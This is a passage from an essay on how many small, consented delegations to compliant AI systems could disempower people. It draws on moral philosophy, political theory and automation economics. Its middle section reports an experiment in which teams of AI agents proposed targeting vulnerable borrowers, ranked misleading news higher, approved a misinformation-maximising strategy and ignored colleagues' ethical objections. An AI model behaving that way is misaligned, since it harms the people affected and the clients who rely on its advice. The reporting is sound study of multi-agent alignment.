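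Harm can also come from many principals acting at once, even when no baseline moves. A hundred housing associations each have a compliant AI system, and each can gain 1 unit by delegating a certain job to it. The job might be a junior post in which one association trains repair workers whom its neighbours later hire. Each time an association delegates the job, the other ninety-nine lose 0.02 units each. If all hundred delegate it, each gains 1 unit but loses 1.98 (99 × 0.02), so each ends up 0.98 units worse off.

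Yet each association gains 1 by delegating, whatever the others do. An inspector who asks whether a delegation noticeably harms anybody will also approve it, because no neighbour loses more than a fiftieth of what the association gains. If she asks the same question at all hundred associations, she will approve changes that together leave every one of them worse off.

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised the best-known case of this kind. At first, each torturer has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's instrument many times. Later, as the New Statesman retells the story, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that turns the switch once on each of a thousand instruments. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

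Parfit thought it absurd to acquit these people, whom he called harmless torturers. He blamed the acquittal on the principle, quoted in Shrader-Frechette (1987), that an act cannot be wrong because of its effects if those effects are imperceptible. Parfit listed this principle as the fifth of five mistakes in what he called moral mathematics. He replied that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause serious harm. If the effects of each torturer's act can't explain why he acts wrongly, then "we must appeal to what the torturers together do".

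This reply appeals to people worried about gradual disempowerment because it would let them condemn a delegation that does no detectable harm by itself. But it requires a way to decide which acts belong to the set. Petersson sees two main possibilities. An act might belong because of its relation to the other acts, or because it shares with them some causal connection to the harm, other than making the harm greater. Neither clearly settles whether the association's first delegation, the letters to tenants, belongs to the set of acts that led to the board's loss of control. If it does, then drafting the letters was wrong, which is hard to believe. If it doesn't, someone has to say where the set begins.

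Parfit later gave up this reply. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote of the supposed mistake of ignoring what groups do, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He had come to think that it is enough to consider the effects of single acts, provided one adds them up over everyone affected. On this view, each harmless torturer acts wrongly because he slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims, and the total increase is as large as if he had inflicted it all on one person.

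Parfit tested this by imagining a torturer's innocent nephew who visits on a holiday, when nobody else is at work, and presses the button once while lightning supplies the rest of the current. Many people think the nephew does nothing wrong. Parfit disagreed, because the nephew's act has exactly the same effect on the victims as a torturer's act on a working day. It shouldn't matter whether the rest of the current comes from lightning or from other torturers.

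The same method works for the hundred associations. When one association delegates, it gains 1 and the others lose 1.98 in total. An inspector who added up all the losses would therefore reject even the first delegation, without knowing what the other ninety-nine associations planned to do. So a better test of single actions does catch this kind of harm without considering groups, but the inspector would have to look well beyond the association she was inspecting. Parfit also allowed that people may find it easier to take such harms seriously if they think of themselves as members of a group that does great damage, though he called this only a practical merit.

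Adding up losses also requires the inspector to weigh different kinds of loss against one another. In *The Two Genie Game*, Lewis-Sandy (2026) built a mathematical model of an AI agent that does this for every request. The agent scores the harm of each possible response on four dimensions and compares it with the harm of doing nothing. By its own scoring, the agent's final response is never worse than refusing. The community can still end up worse off if the agent's weights for these dimensions differ too much from the community's, or if the harm arrives after the period the agent considers.

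Suppose an audit gives a missed repair ten times the weight of a unit of lost staff skill. A delegation that prevents one missed repair but destroys five units of skill then scores 10 − 5 = 5. Tenants who care equally about both would score it 1 − 5 = −4. A hundred such delegations would each pass the audit comfortably, yet together they would leave the tenants 400 points worse off on their own scale. This can happen even if the audit considers everyone and rejects any delegation it scores as a net loss, because its weights differ from the tenants'.

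### The fifth function

Thresholds cause a different problem, because the harm from one delegation depends on how many others there are. Suppose the association has ten functions, such as repairs, purchasing and recruitment. It can automate any of them, but it can later return the work to people only if at least six functions are still staffed, because the remaining staff have to train the newcomers and cover for them in the meantime.

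The association automates four functions one at a time, and each decision is fully reversible. People still perform six functions and could resume the other four. Then the association automates a fifth. Only five functions now have staff, so nobody can resume any of the automated ones. The number of functions people can perform or resume drops from ten to five, and each later automation removes one more. The fifth decision does far more damage than the others, although it may concern the smallest function and look exactly like the previous four.

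A test of single actions can catch the fifth automation, but only if the inspector asks whether staff could still resume all the work afterwards, rather than whether the new system does it well. She would also have to know that the limit is six, which the association might discover only by trying to take work back and failing. If she knew only that a limit existed, she would have to assume that even the first automation might cross it.

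But the test fails when two people act together. If six functions still have staff and two managers each automate one on the same morning, the number of functions that people can perform or resume falls from ten to four. If either manager had held back, the other's decision would still have taken the association below the limit, and people could have performed or resumed only five. Each manager's decision therefore made a difference of one function. Both answers are correct, but together they account for only two of the six functions lost.

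In one of Parfit's examples, two men shoot him at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither man made him worse off than he would otherwise have been. In the 1988 draft, Parfit deals with such cases by looking at what each person had reason to expect. A manager who goes ahead will cause the association to lose one function if her colleague also goes ahead, and five if he doesn't. If she thinks the two are equally likely, she should expect to cause a loss of three, which may well be enough to stop her.

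But if she is certain that he will go ahead, her expected loss falls back to one function and the automation passes the test again. At this point in his argument, Parfit turns to why the men fired, since a bad motive may still deserve blame. Motive is little help here, because a manager who wants to spend less on administration has a respectable one, and her AI system is only doing as she asked.

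Philosophers still disagree about how far probability can explain why a single act is wrong when the harm comes from many acts together. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) sets out the problem for consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. Consequentialism condemns an act only if it makes a difference, yet in these cases the act seems wrong because of what happens when everybody does the same. Kagan answers that there must be a threshold somewhere, so each act has some chance of triggering the harm. Shrader-Frechette also favoured probability, arguing that probabilistic risk assessment handles allegedly imperceptible effects better than Parfit's framework does. Nefsky treats such arguments as one of two ways to solve the problem, the one which holds that the individual act does make a difference. She has also criticised Kagan's version.

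For the association, the dispute matters most when people can predict what others will do. While the outcome is uncertain, a manager can weigh the chance that her own decision will be the one that matters. Once she is confident that her colleagues, or the neighbouring associations, will automate regardless, that chance falls close to zero. Each new instance of automation therefore becomes easier to justify as people grow more convinced that automation is inevitable.

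The economist Alfred Kahn described a real loss of this kind in 1966, under the name "the tyranny of small decisions". Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his main example, a passenger railway that served Ithaca, New York, in the 1950s. It was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or aeroplane whenever they could. The line didn't earn enough to continue and closed in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay, although no single car journey had caused the closure. Kahn's general point was that a hundred consumers can each make a small choice, and the market can combine those choices into one large outcome that the same consumers might have voted against if asked.

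The railway company made one large decision that people could see and object to. The housing association may never make such a decision, because nobody proposes that its staff should become unable to run it or has to defend that outcome. Whether it would help that somebody asked for each delegation is a separate question about consent.

### Teams of agents that share one model

All these cases rely on invented numbers. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on the closely related question of whether a single AI agent's good conduct carries over to a team of such agents. They gave 12 tasks to one agent and to a team, all running on the same underlying model, so any difference had to come from the way the work was organised.

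Ten of the tasks asked for business advice. Shen and colleagues based each on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending or cheating in emissions tests. In one task, a bank wants to increase its consumer loan profits by 25 per cent within 18 months. Its data show that it earns most from poorer households and some minority communities, who often extend their loans and pay late fees. The teams had managers, specialists and interns who emailed each other. To make the comparison fair, Shen and colleagues gave the single agent the same list of roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them.

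The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend news articles, using data in which false stories attract more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treatment costs eight times as much as sending the patient home. The experimenters could run these programs and count the false stories recommended and the sepsis cases missed. For the business advice, they used a panel of AI graders, which scored each proposal from 1 to 7 against criteria adapted from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. Many of the experimenters work at Anthropic.

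With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than the single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. In the ten advisory tasks, the single agents scored an average of 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because the single agents refused more often, and refusals receive nearly full marks for ethics. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

In the bank example, a single agent declined to target vulnerable customers and proposed clearer terms and financial education. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team recommended concentrating on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and planned how to document the strategy so that the bank could defend it to regulators. The team scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

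AI graders might have been rewarding cautious language, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know whether a proposal came from a team or a single agent, and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and the teams' averaged 0.38. The raters were crowdworkers rather than ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the study couldn't measure how closely raters agreed. But the gap is unlikely to be just a quirk of the AI graders.

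Shen and colleagues identified two mechanisms behind the failures by reading the agents' messages. One was decomposition. When a manager agent divided a task into parts, constraints it didn't write into a part tended to get lost. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those asked only for financial projections or a web search did what they were asked. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation saying the program should minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more misleading they seemed. False stories made up 88 per cent of that team's recommendations, compared with 20 per cent for the single agent.

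The other mechanism was failed coordination. Some agents did notice problems and emailed their colleagues about them. The colleagues ignored the emails, carried on with their own parts and then stopped writing to the agents who had objected. In the software teams, one agent asked another to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the second agent agreed, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Having a reviewer may have made things worse, since each agent could assume that another was responsible for ethics.

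Splitting a harmful task among agents seems to show, in practice, that the inference from acceptable actions to an acceptable result can fail. The agent that searched the web and the one that projected the bank's revenue did nothing objectionable. But some individual actions were clearly unacceptable. One agent wrote a final proposal that targeted poor neighbourhoods, and an inspector who read only that document would have rejected it. The experiments therefore mix harmless contributions to a harmful whole with harmful actions by individual agents. Only the harmless contributions are relevant to what would happen if every AI system were compliant.

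The gap also varied a great deal between models. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a later version, and scored ethics from 0 to 1. Teams still scored lower than single agents, but the gap fell from 0.48 to about 0.05 in the advisory tasks and from 0.15 to less than 0.01 in the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task, because the newer model made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount.

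Claude Sonnet 4 showed about as large a gap as Opus 4.1, but two OpenAI models mostly showed none. The lack of a gap doesn't necessarily mean that they behaved well. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, which left the team little room to do worse, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format. When Shen and colleagues graded the OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published specification, they found differences in only some of the scenarios.

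These results suggest that good conduct doesn't automatically carry over from an agent to a team, though it sometimes very nearly does. The gap between agents and teams changed so much between two versions of Claude that results from 2025 models are a poor guide to its size in later ones. The change is also encouraging for developers, because the improvement in the advisory and sepsis tasks came from a better model, with no change in how the teams were organised. But the news task is a reason to test teams directly, since nobody could have predicted from the single agents' scores which gap would close.

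None of these scores measures disempowerment. The people in the scenarios had no control to lose, and each run ended when the team delivered its proposal or program. If a team of agents wrote a hundred proposals for a client, the client's staff could forget how to write them even if every proposal received the highest ethics score.

### Whether alignment composes

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues more generally from this experiment and several others that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of AI systems can behave badly even if each member is aligned with the people it serves. He cites a study by De Marzo and colleagues, in which pressure to conform pushed whole populations of agents towards the opposite of the opinion each would have held by default. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and found that private messages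 could lead them to pursue conflicting ones. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing only the order in which agents interacted substantially changed the group's decisions.

Großmann concedes that these studies define alignment differently, and that none of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. This matters a great deal here, because the argument being tested starts from parts that are all acceptable. De Marzo and colleagues, for example, count an agent as aligned if it follows its own default position. When conformity pulls the population the other way, many agents have stopped following their defaults, so by that definition they are misaligned as well as the population.

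He also gives examples in which each part stays acceptable. In one, a small group of hackers gives up on a target because it runs on unfamiliar software. An AI system could make the attack feasible by explaining the software's architecture, interpreting some logs and adapting some existing code, all of which a harmless system might reasonably do for a stranger. This is a threshold case like that of the ten functions, but it belongs with misuse because somebody intends the harm.

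Another of his examples involves no bad intent and fits gradual disempowerment better. It comes from work by Ensign and colleagues on software that decides where to send police patrols. Officers record more crime where there are more officers, and the software learns from those records, then sends still more officers to the same area. This can run out of control even if the officers accurately record the crime rate wherever they patrol. Someone reviewing a single day's patrol plan would find that it followed sensibly from the data, and would see the problem only by looking at where the data came from.

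Developers could align and check groups of AI systems as well as the individual systems. Großmann thinks this is worth doing but that the same problem could recur when aligned groups deal with other groups, with people and with institutions whose incentives change. Nothing guarantees that good conduct will survive those interactions either, so someone has to establish it again at each level.

This is a convincing argument against relying on guarantees for single systems, but it doesn't show that groups of well-behaved systems will probably behave badly. Aircraft makers test the engine and then the whole aircraft because a sound engine doesn't guarantee a sound aircraft, yet most aircraft fly well. The gap also nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, which is another reason not to treat failure as the normal result. Großmann regards alignment as useful for controlling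 risk and objects only to treating it as a complete solution.

The comparison with aircraft is less reassuring for the largest assembly. A company can test a team of agents before relying on it, and can withdraw the team if it performs badly. In gradual disempowerment, the largest assembly is a whole society, including its firms, its government and everyone's AI systems, and nobody can test that before putting it to use.

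## Whether asking for every delegation makes the outcome legitimate

The housing association's board can defend the outcome by saying that it asked for each delegation. It requested the letters, the schedules, the ordering and the budget, got truthful answers, and could have refused at any point. On this view, if the board now has little say over the budget, it chose that, and people haven't lost control when they get what they chose.

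This defence claims both that nobody has a complaint about the outcome and that the board has lost no control. Consent may support the first claim without supporting the second. A woman who gives her house to her nephew can't complain that he lives in it, but she has still lost control of the house.

### Just steps from a just start

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic form of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." As Rodgers and Rodgers (2017) explain in *Wilt Chamberlain Redux*, he compared just transfers to valid inferences. In his view, just transfers never lead from just holdings to unjust ones, in the same way that valid inferences never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

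Nozick's example starts from whatever distribution of wealth the reader thinks fairest. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, agrees to play if every spectator drops a quarter into a box for him. By the end of the season a million people have done so, and he is $250,000 richer. The spectators were entitled to their quarters and gave them up gladly, so anyone who calls the new distribution unjust has to explain how the injustice arose. To preserve the old one, someone would have to keep stopping people from spending their money, or keep taking it back from Chamberlain.

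The argument applies easily to delegation. The association started in an acceptable position, and every step was requested, truthfully described and harmless. An inspector who forbids the board to delegate the budget takes a decision away from the board in order to protect its power to decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* reports his view that a society may enforce only an "ethics of respect", a set of negative rights (roughly, rights against interference). A board that automates its own purchasing violates nobody's negative rights.

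Eric Mack, another libertarian, adds the practical complaint that people can never know what is theirs under a theory that keeps adjusting their shares to fit a pattern. Rodgers and Rodgers defend this complaint. A cap on the total amount of delegation would have the same fault. The board couldn't know whether it was allowed to keep last year's arrangement, because the answer would change with every new system and with what other associations had done since.

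A ban would also hurt people who gain influence by delegating, such as a tenant who is too ill to attend meetings. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates learned how absent residents vote and voted in their place. Influence became more equal, minorities got their way more often, and the results came closer to those of a full turnout.

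This argument seems close to conclusive for the letters to tenants, but it is less convincing for the budget. In Nozick's example, each spectator knowingly gives up a quarter. The board never handed over its real authority. It kept its vote but lost the control behind it as a side effect of other decisions. Nozick's principle settles who is entitled to things people have transferred, so it does not apply to control that the board never transferred.

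### Consent to a step, to the sequence and to its permanence

A man who lends his neighbour the car every Saturday for two years has consented to about a hundred loans. He may never have agreed to a weekly arrangement, and he certainly hasn't agreed to give the car away. Similarly, the board's minutes record its consent to many single steps, but not to their combined result or to making that result permanent.

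The board could have consented to the whole sequence if, in the first year, it had considered a plan that listed every delegation it was likely to make and estimated what the staff would still be able to do afterwards. An honest system would have helped write the plan. The estimate would have been rough, but a board that read it and went ahead would have a much better claim to have chosen its present position.

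A compliant system can't make a delegation permanent on request. If the board orders the system to ignore any later order to stop, and it obeys, it will one day resist the people in charge of it, so it is no longer corrigible. A delegation becomes permanent when the organization loses the people and skills needed to take the work back, and the people who asked for letters and schedules didn't ask for that loss.

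Carrying on is good evidence of the board's tacit consent only while stopping is a realistic option. In the first year, the staff could easily have resumed the work, so the board's silence was some evidence of consent. By the third year, it may mean only that stopping has become too difficult.

### Whether people would delegate again

Experiments with artificial agents give some idea of whether people who have delegated want to keep delegating. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people into groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120 units, the players kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing it.

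Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves, compared with 13 of 15 when participants had to pick a software agent to play for them and couldn't change it during the game. Committing in advance seems to have helped, perhaps because nobody could stop contributing out of anger at another player. Yet most people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time. Participants who had set their agent's rules were more willing to delegate again, but most of them would also have preferred to play for themselves.

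Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to give up agency. Han and colleagues suggest another reason, that players' winnings were more unequal in the delegating groups. If that is the reason, participants may have minded the result more than the loss of control.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in two simpler tasks, reporting die rolls for money and declaring income for tax. Participants did the task themselves and also wrote instructions for a human agent and an AI agent. Afterwards, 74 per cent in each study preferred to do the task themselves in future. In a separate study where participants could choose whether to delegate, about half did.

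These results suggest that people can value making a decision themselves even when their group does better if they delegate it. A board's satisfaction with its repairs is therefore weak evidence that it would choose the whole arrangement again. The results don't show that people regret delegations they asked for, because the experimenters had told these participants to delegate. The stakes were also tiny, and the agents saved a few minutes rather than a salary.

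People do reconsider when given the chance. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), 460 people played a similar game in groups of four, then an unannounced second game. Participants with agents could reprogram them between games, and they changed their behaviour more often than those who played for themselves. After a failure, they typically contributed more. But these people could see that they had failed, still understood the game and could revise their choice without penalty. The association's board may have none of these advantages.

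### Power that nobody meant to create

In *Justice, freedom, and market transactions*, G. A. Cohen (2009), a socialist, complains that Nozick was so sure of his formula that he applied it without arguing for it. Cohen objects to the Chamberlain example because wealth gives its owner power over other people, and spectators thinking about basketball may not foresee how much power their quarters will give Chamberlain. Similarly, the board was thinking about boilers and didn't set out to give a software company influence over its budget.

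A defender of Nozick can deal with the lack of foresight by tightening the principle so that voluntary steps preserve justice only if everyone involved would still have agreed had they known the result. A board that had read an honest forecast would pass this test. But knowledge doesn't always help people who have to decide separately. The blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) points out, in discussing Cohen, that each fan might prefer an equal society to a basketball game and still see no point in staying home unless enough others did the same. Cohen's remedy was a democratically approved tax that limits differences in wealth. People could then buy tickets freely without risking something they valued more.

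The parties' foresight does not protect people outside the exchange. Nozick claimed that these outsiders have no grounds for complaint, since they still own what they owned before. Cohen replied that what a person can do with her share depends on what others have, so third parties, "including the as yet unborn", may have reason to oppose the deal. Nozick did accept that nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world.

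Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, measured a small harm of this kind. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played two-person games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the players. Players who had the option delegated about 40 per cent of their decisions and generally thought this appropriate. The people on the other side chose to trust in 62 per cent of cases when ChatGPT was deciding, compared with 74 per cent when a person was, and their choices slightly reduced the players' earnings. So delegation left people who hadn't chosen it a little worse off, though partly through their own distrust. The effect disappeared when they couldn't tell whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, but an honest system couldn't always avoid the harm this way, because it would have to admit its part if anyone asked.

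Cohen's point about third parties needs a limit, because almost every purchase affects somebody else, and libertarians have proposed one. Gordon Barnes objected to Nozick that many harmless exchanges could together produce extreme inequality and serious harm. Rodgers and Rodgers reply that Nozick adopted John Locke's proviso that acquiring property must not worsen other people's situation, and that he seems to have extended it to transfers, so a series of transfers can violate it. Mack's version of the proviso forbids people to use even legitimately acquired property in ways that severely nullify someone else's capacity to act on the world for her own purposes.

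That would rule out absolute disempowerment and probably some milder kinds. But if a series of transfers can break the proviso, an inspector can't tell whether one transfer is just by looking at it alone, because the answer depends on what came before it. Nozick expected free markets to stay within the proviso, since private property tends to increase the supply of goods. Whether an economy of AI delegations would do so is an open empirical question.

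### Fair agreements and what surrounds them

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, Rawls's original idea was to treat fair distribution as a background matter, to be settled by the constitution and the laws that structure institutions. He used this idea against views like Nozick's in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1977), and it did not require him to find fault with any of the exchanges.

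Rawls argued that an agreement is fair only if the conditions around it are fair, for example if neither side is too weak to bargain. Over time, the combined results of many separate agreements can make those conditions unfair, even if every agreement was fair when people made it. Nobody who signs a contract can foresee its effect in combination with millions of others, and it would be unreasonable to demand that they try. Rawls therefore wanted a division of labour in which individuals follow fairly simple rules when they deal with one another, while institutions such as income and inheritance taxes keep restoring fair conditions.

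When the association's director asked for the letters, she could have written them herself, hired someone or tried another product, and she could tell a good letter from a bad one. The board had no second set of figures when it accepted the budget, and no employee who could produce one. Both decisions were voluntary, but earlier delegations had removed most of the alternatives that would have made the board's decision a free choice.

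This reply seems to me the most useful for gradual disempowerment, because it assumes neither bad faith nor carelessness. It also leaves the board free to delegate, provided somebody maintains the alternatives. It is hard to say which background conditions matter and who should maintain them. Rawls was concerned mainly with wealth and opportunity, so adding practical skills and independent sources of advice extends his argument. Mack would object that the rules could change every year. Rawls could answer that people can plan around a tax announced in advance, and that they could also plan around, for example, a standing duty to keep some trained staff.

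### Living well at someone else's discretion

Philip Pettit, the leading defender of the republican account of freedom, holds that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked and the slave depends on his goodwill to live well. Bales notes that on this view, the ability to control someone is enough for domination, even if no one uses it. If Pettit is right, the association could be unfree even if its tenants are happy and its staff are well paid.

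However, the company that sells a compliant system is a better candidate for master than the system itself, which stops when told to. The company can raise the price, withdraw the product or change how the system ranks suppliers, and a board that can't manage without the system can do little to make the company consider the board's interests.

Consent can make some power over people acceptable. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, and it improves their skills and careers, so it would be wrong to say the coach disempowers them. But players can normally leave, complain or get a coach replaced. If they had forgotten how to play without this coach, the consent they gave in their first season would count for much less.

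Pettit's account doesn't cover the most distinctive cases of gradual disempowerment. He holds that the dominating party must be an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, and never just a system or network. If thousands of compliant AI systems, each serving a different principal, push the economy in a direction nobody intended, there may be no such agent. People would have lost influence without anyone else gaining the power to interfere with them at will. The republican argument therefore supports complaints against vendors, owners and officials, but not against the drift itself.

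### Hard cases

Suppose a healthy adult lets a compliant system make all her decisions, including what she eats, where she works and whom she sees. She is content and can stop whenever she likes. Cohen's point about third parties hardly applies unless she has children, and one person's habits don't erode anyone's background conditions. Pettit would ask who controls the system, but he could ask the same about her bank. Anyone who forced her to decide for herself would be exercising the kind of power he condemns. Her choice deserves respect, even though she directs her life less than she did.

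A request to make the arrangement irrevocable is harder to respect. Nozick thought that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery. John Stuart Mill thought it should not, because that person would be using his freedom to give up all his future freedom. Respecting a woman's choice at forty doesn't obviously require anyone to ignore her at fifty, when she wants to take back control of her life. A compliant system would refuse to make the arrangement irrevocable, as Mill's view implies, because it has to remain corrigible.

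Suppose a town of 5,000 people has an advice office where human staff help residents challenge bills and official decisions. Ninety per cent of the residents switch to an AI adviser, so the office can't cover its costs and closes. The other 500 never agreed to the closure. On Nozick's view they have lost no right, because nobody was obliged to keep using the office. A rule forcing the majority to keep using it would put 4,500 people under the control of 500.

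Much depends on what the minority has lost. If the AI adviser is just as good and they only preferred talking to a person, they are like people whose favourite café has closed. Mack's limit wouldn't protect them, because they can still pursue their purposes by other means. But if the council's decisions come from the same supplier as the advice, and there is no other practical way to challenge them, the 500 have lost a means of holding power to account. So have the 4,500, who may not have noticed. Rawls's reply suits this case best. The town could let everyone choose their adviser and pay for a small independent office out of taxes, at a modest cost to the majority.

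Thirty years later, a new generation inherits an arrangement it never consented to. That alone can't make the arrangement illegitimate, since nobody consents to the language, roads or constitution they are born into. People accept an inherited constitution more readily if they can amend it. Cohen's description of workers in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* fits heirs who can't in practice change what they inherit. They face "a structure generated by a history of market transactions", and their rights are not matched by effective powers. The heirs may have every vote their grandparents had, but nobody who knows how to run the services they vote on.

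Their grandparents could reply that refusing to delegate would also have constrained the heirs, by leaving them poorer and perhaps sicker. That can justify a good deal of delegation, but it is a much less persuasive reason for letting the last people with the relevant skills retire without successors, which the grandparents could have prevented at fairly little expense.

Finally, suppose a society holds a long and honest debate, and 70 per cent of voters choose to hand its government over to compliant AI systems, knowing what the whole sequence will involve and that it will be permanent. The objection about foresight no longer applies. Overruling the vote to keep the voters in control would itself take control away from them.

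Whether the vote was fair depends partly on the voters' circumstances. National Affairs' *Rawls and the Market Economy* observes that poor people could rationally bargain away their civil liberties under a Lockean social contract. For Rawls, people's rights depend on what they would agree to in a fair contract, so a bargain made out of need is little evidence of what those rights are. If most of the 70 per cent voted for the handover because it came with an income they couldn't otherwise get, their consent is weaker than the figure suggests.

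Even a comfortable and well-informed majority can consent only for itself. It may hand the government over to AI systems and accept everything it expects to follow in its own lifetime, but a permanent handover would also deny later electorates the same choice without giving them a vote. A handover that lapsed every ten years unless voters renewed it would give this majority nearly everything it asked for and let later voters decide for themselves, as long as the country still had people able to govern if the vote went against renewal.

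## Economic life: work, income and business decisions

A housing association whose board is willing to pay can keep a job that software would do more cheaply, but a company with rivals has less choice. Suppose two companies manage blocks of flats for private landlords, and one hands its rent collection, repairs and purchasing to a compliant AI system. Its costs fall by a fifth, and it cuts its fees. The other company must then do the same, persuade landlords to pay extra for human staff, or lose contracts.

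In the economic argument for gradual disempowerment, firms delegate work to AI systems because it is cheaper, and competition forces their rivals to do the same. As a result, income moves from wages to the owners of capital. AI systems then take over decisions about spending and investment as well, and production depends less and less on what most people want. Any of these steps might not happen, and the evidence is much stronger for the early ones than for the later ones.

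### From cheaper work to different products

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to undercut human labour for several reasons. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a skilled worker needs years of training. Employers must also follow rules on minimum wages, safety and social security for their staff, but few comparable rules apply to software. Managers face pressure to delegate to AI too, because a firm that insists on having people check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't.

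In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed stable for over a century. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. These figures overlap because one measures income and the other measures spending in the same economy. Much of ordinary people's influence over production comes from being paid for their work and spending the money on things they want.

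If firms replace their employees with AI systems, the money that paid their wages goes to the owners of the firms, the software and the data centres. A household without wages buys less, so producers have less reason to care what it wants. The economy could still grow quickly while building more data centres and running fewer buses.

Workers also influence production by refusing work. A company with a bad reputation has to pay more to recruit, and a strike can stop a factory. A compliant AI system does any lawful and harmless work that its principal requests, so a disreputable firm could staff itself with such systems as easily as a respected one.

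Delegated spending is harder to judge. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, and to guide what consumers buy. A shopper whose assistant finds the shoes she wanted at a lower price has lost nothing. But a human purchasing manager might favour a supplier in her own town, or avoid one that treats its drivers badly, without being told to. A system told to minimise costs would leave out such preferences unless somebody stated them.

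People could grow richer while all this happens, in which case their disempowerment would be relative. It would become absolute if firms running AI systems could outbid households for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable in an otherwise wealthy economy. That risk depends largely on what happens to people's incomes, starting with wages.

### How wages can rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which machines gradually become able to do everything people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs for each. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do those below a threshold that rises over time. Output requires every kind of task, so when machines do some of them cheaply, the work left for people becomes more valuable.

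With the parameter values in their simulations, output while labour is still scarce is

*Y* = *A* / [*f*²/*K* + (1 − *f*)²/*L*],

where *f* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and *A* measures productivity. The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output. Korinek and Suh start with *f* at about 61 per cent, *K* at 4.6, *L* at 1 and *A* at 0.5. Holding capital at that level and varying only *f* gives these results, with output and wages set to 100 at the starting point:

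| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 59 | 82 | 91% |
| 50% | 77 | 96 | 82% |
| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

Automation raises wages at first because the economy becomes more productive, but later it crowds workers into the few tasks that remain. Once 82 per cent of tasks are automated, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need, so some have to compete directly with machines. Every worker's wage then falls to what a unit of capital earns, even though nearly a fifth of tasks still require a person.

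Holding capital fixed in a model makes wages fall too early, because investment adds machines and makes workers scarcer again relative to machines. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, which let capital grow, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete if machines take 20 years to become able to do everything. If they take five years, wages collapse after about three.

Other scenarios in the paper end well for workers. In one, a burst of automation leaves a long series of difficult tasks, and wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year. If enough tasks always remain beyond machines, wages can rise forever. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as judge and priest, and enough reserved jobs would keep wages growing even if machines could do all the work. But a fixed supply of something essential, such as minerals, would eventually pull wages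 down even under slow automation. The result depends mainly on how many tasks stay difficult for machines and how fast automation moves compared with investment, and nobody knows either for the coming decades.

### Firms that automate more than they would jointly choose

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes conditions under which replacing workers with AI harms owners as well as workers, because the replaced workers are also customers.

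In a small case of their model, two identical shops employ most of the people in an isolated town. A worker costs $100 a day, and an AI system that does the same job costs $60. A worker who loses her job finds $25 a day elsewhere, so her income falls by $75. Townspeople spend 80 per cent of their income in the two shops, so each replaced worker reduces the shops' combined revenue by $60 a day, a loss they share equally. The shops sell the same quantity of goods at lower prices, so their profit falls by the full amount of the lost revenue.

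The shop that replaces her saves $40 and loses $30 in sales. It gains $10, and its rival loses $30. The table shows the change in one shop's daily profit for each job, depending on what both shops do with all their jobs:

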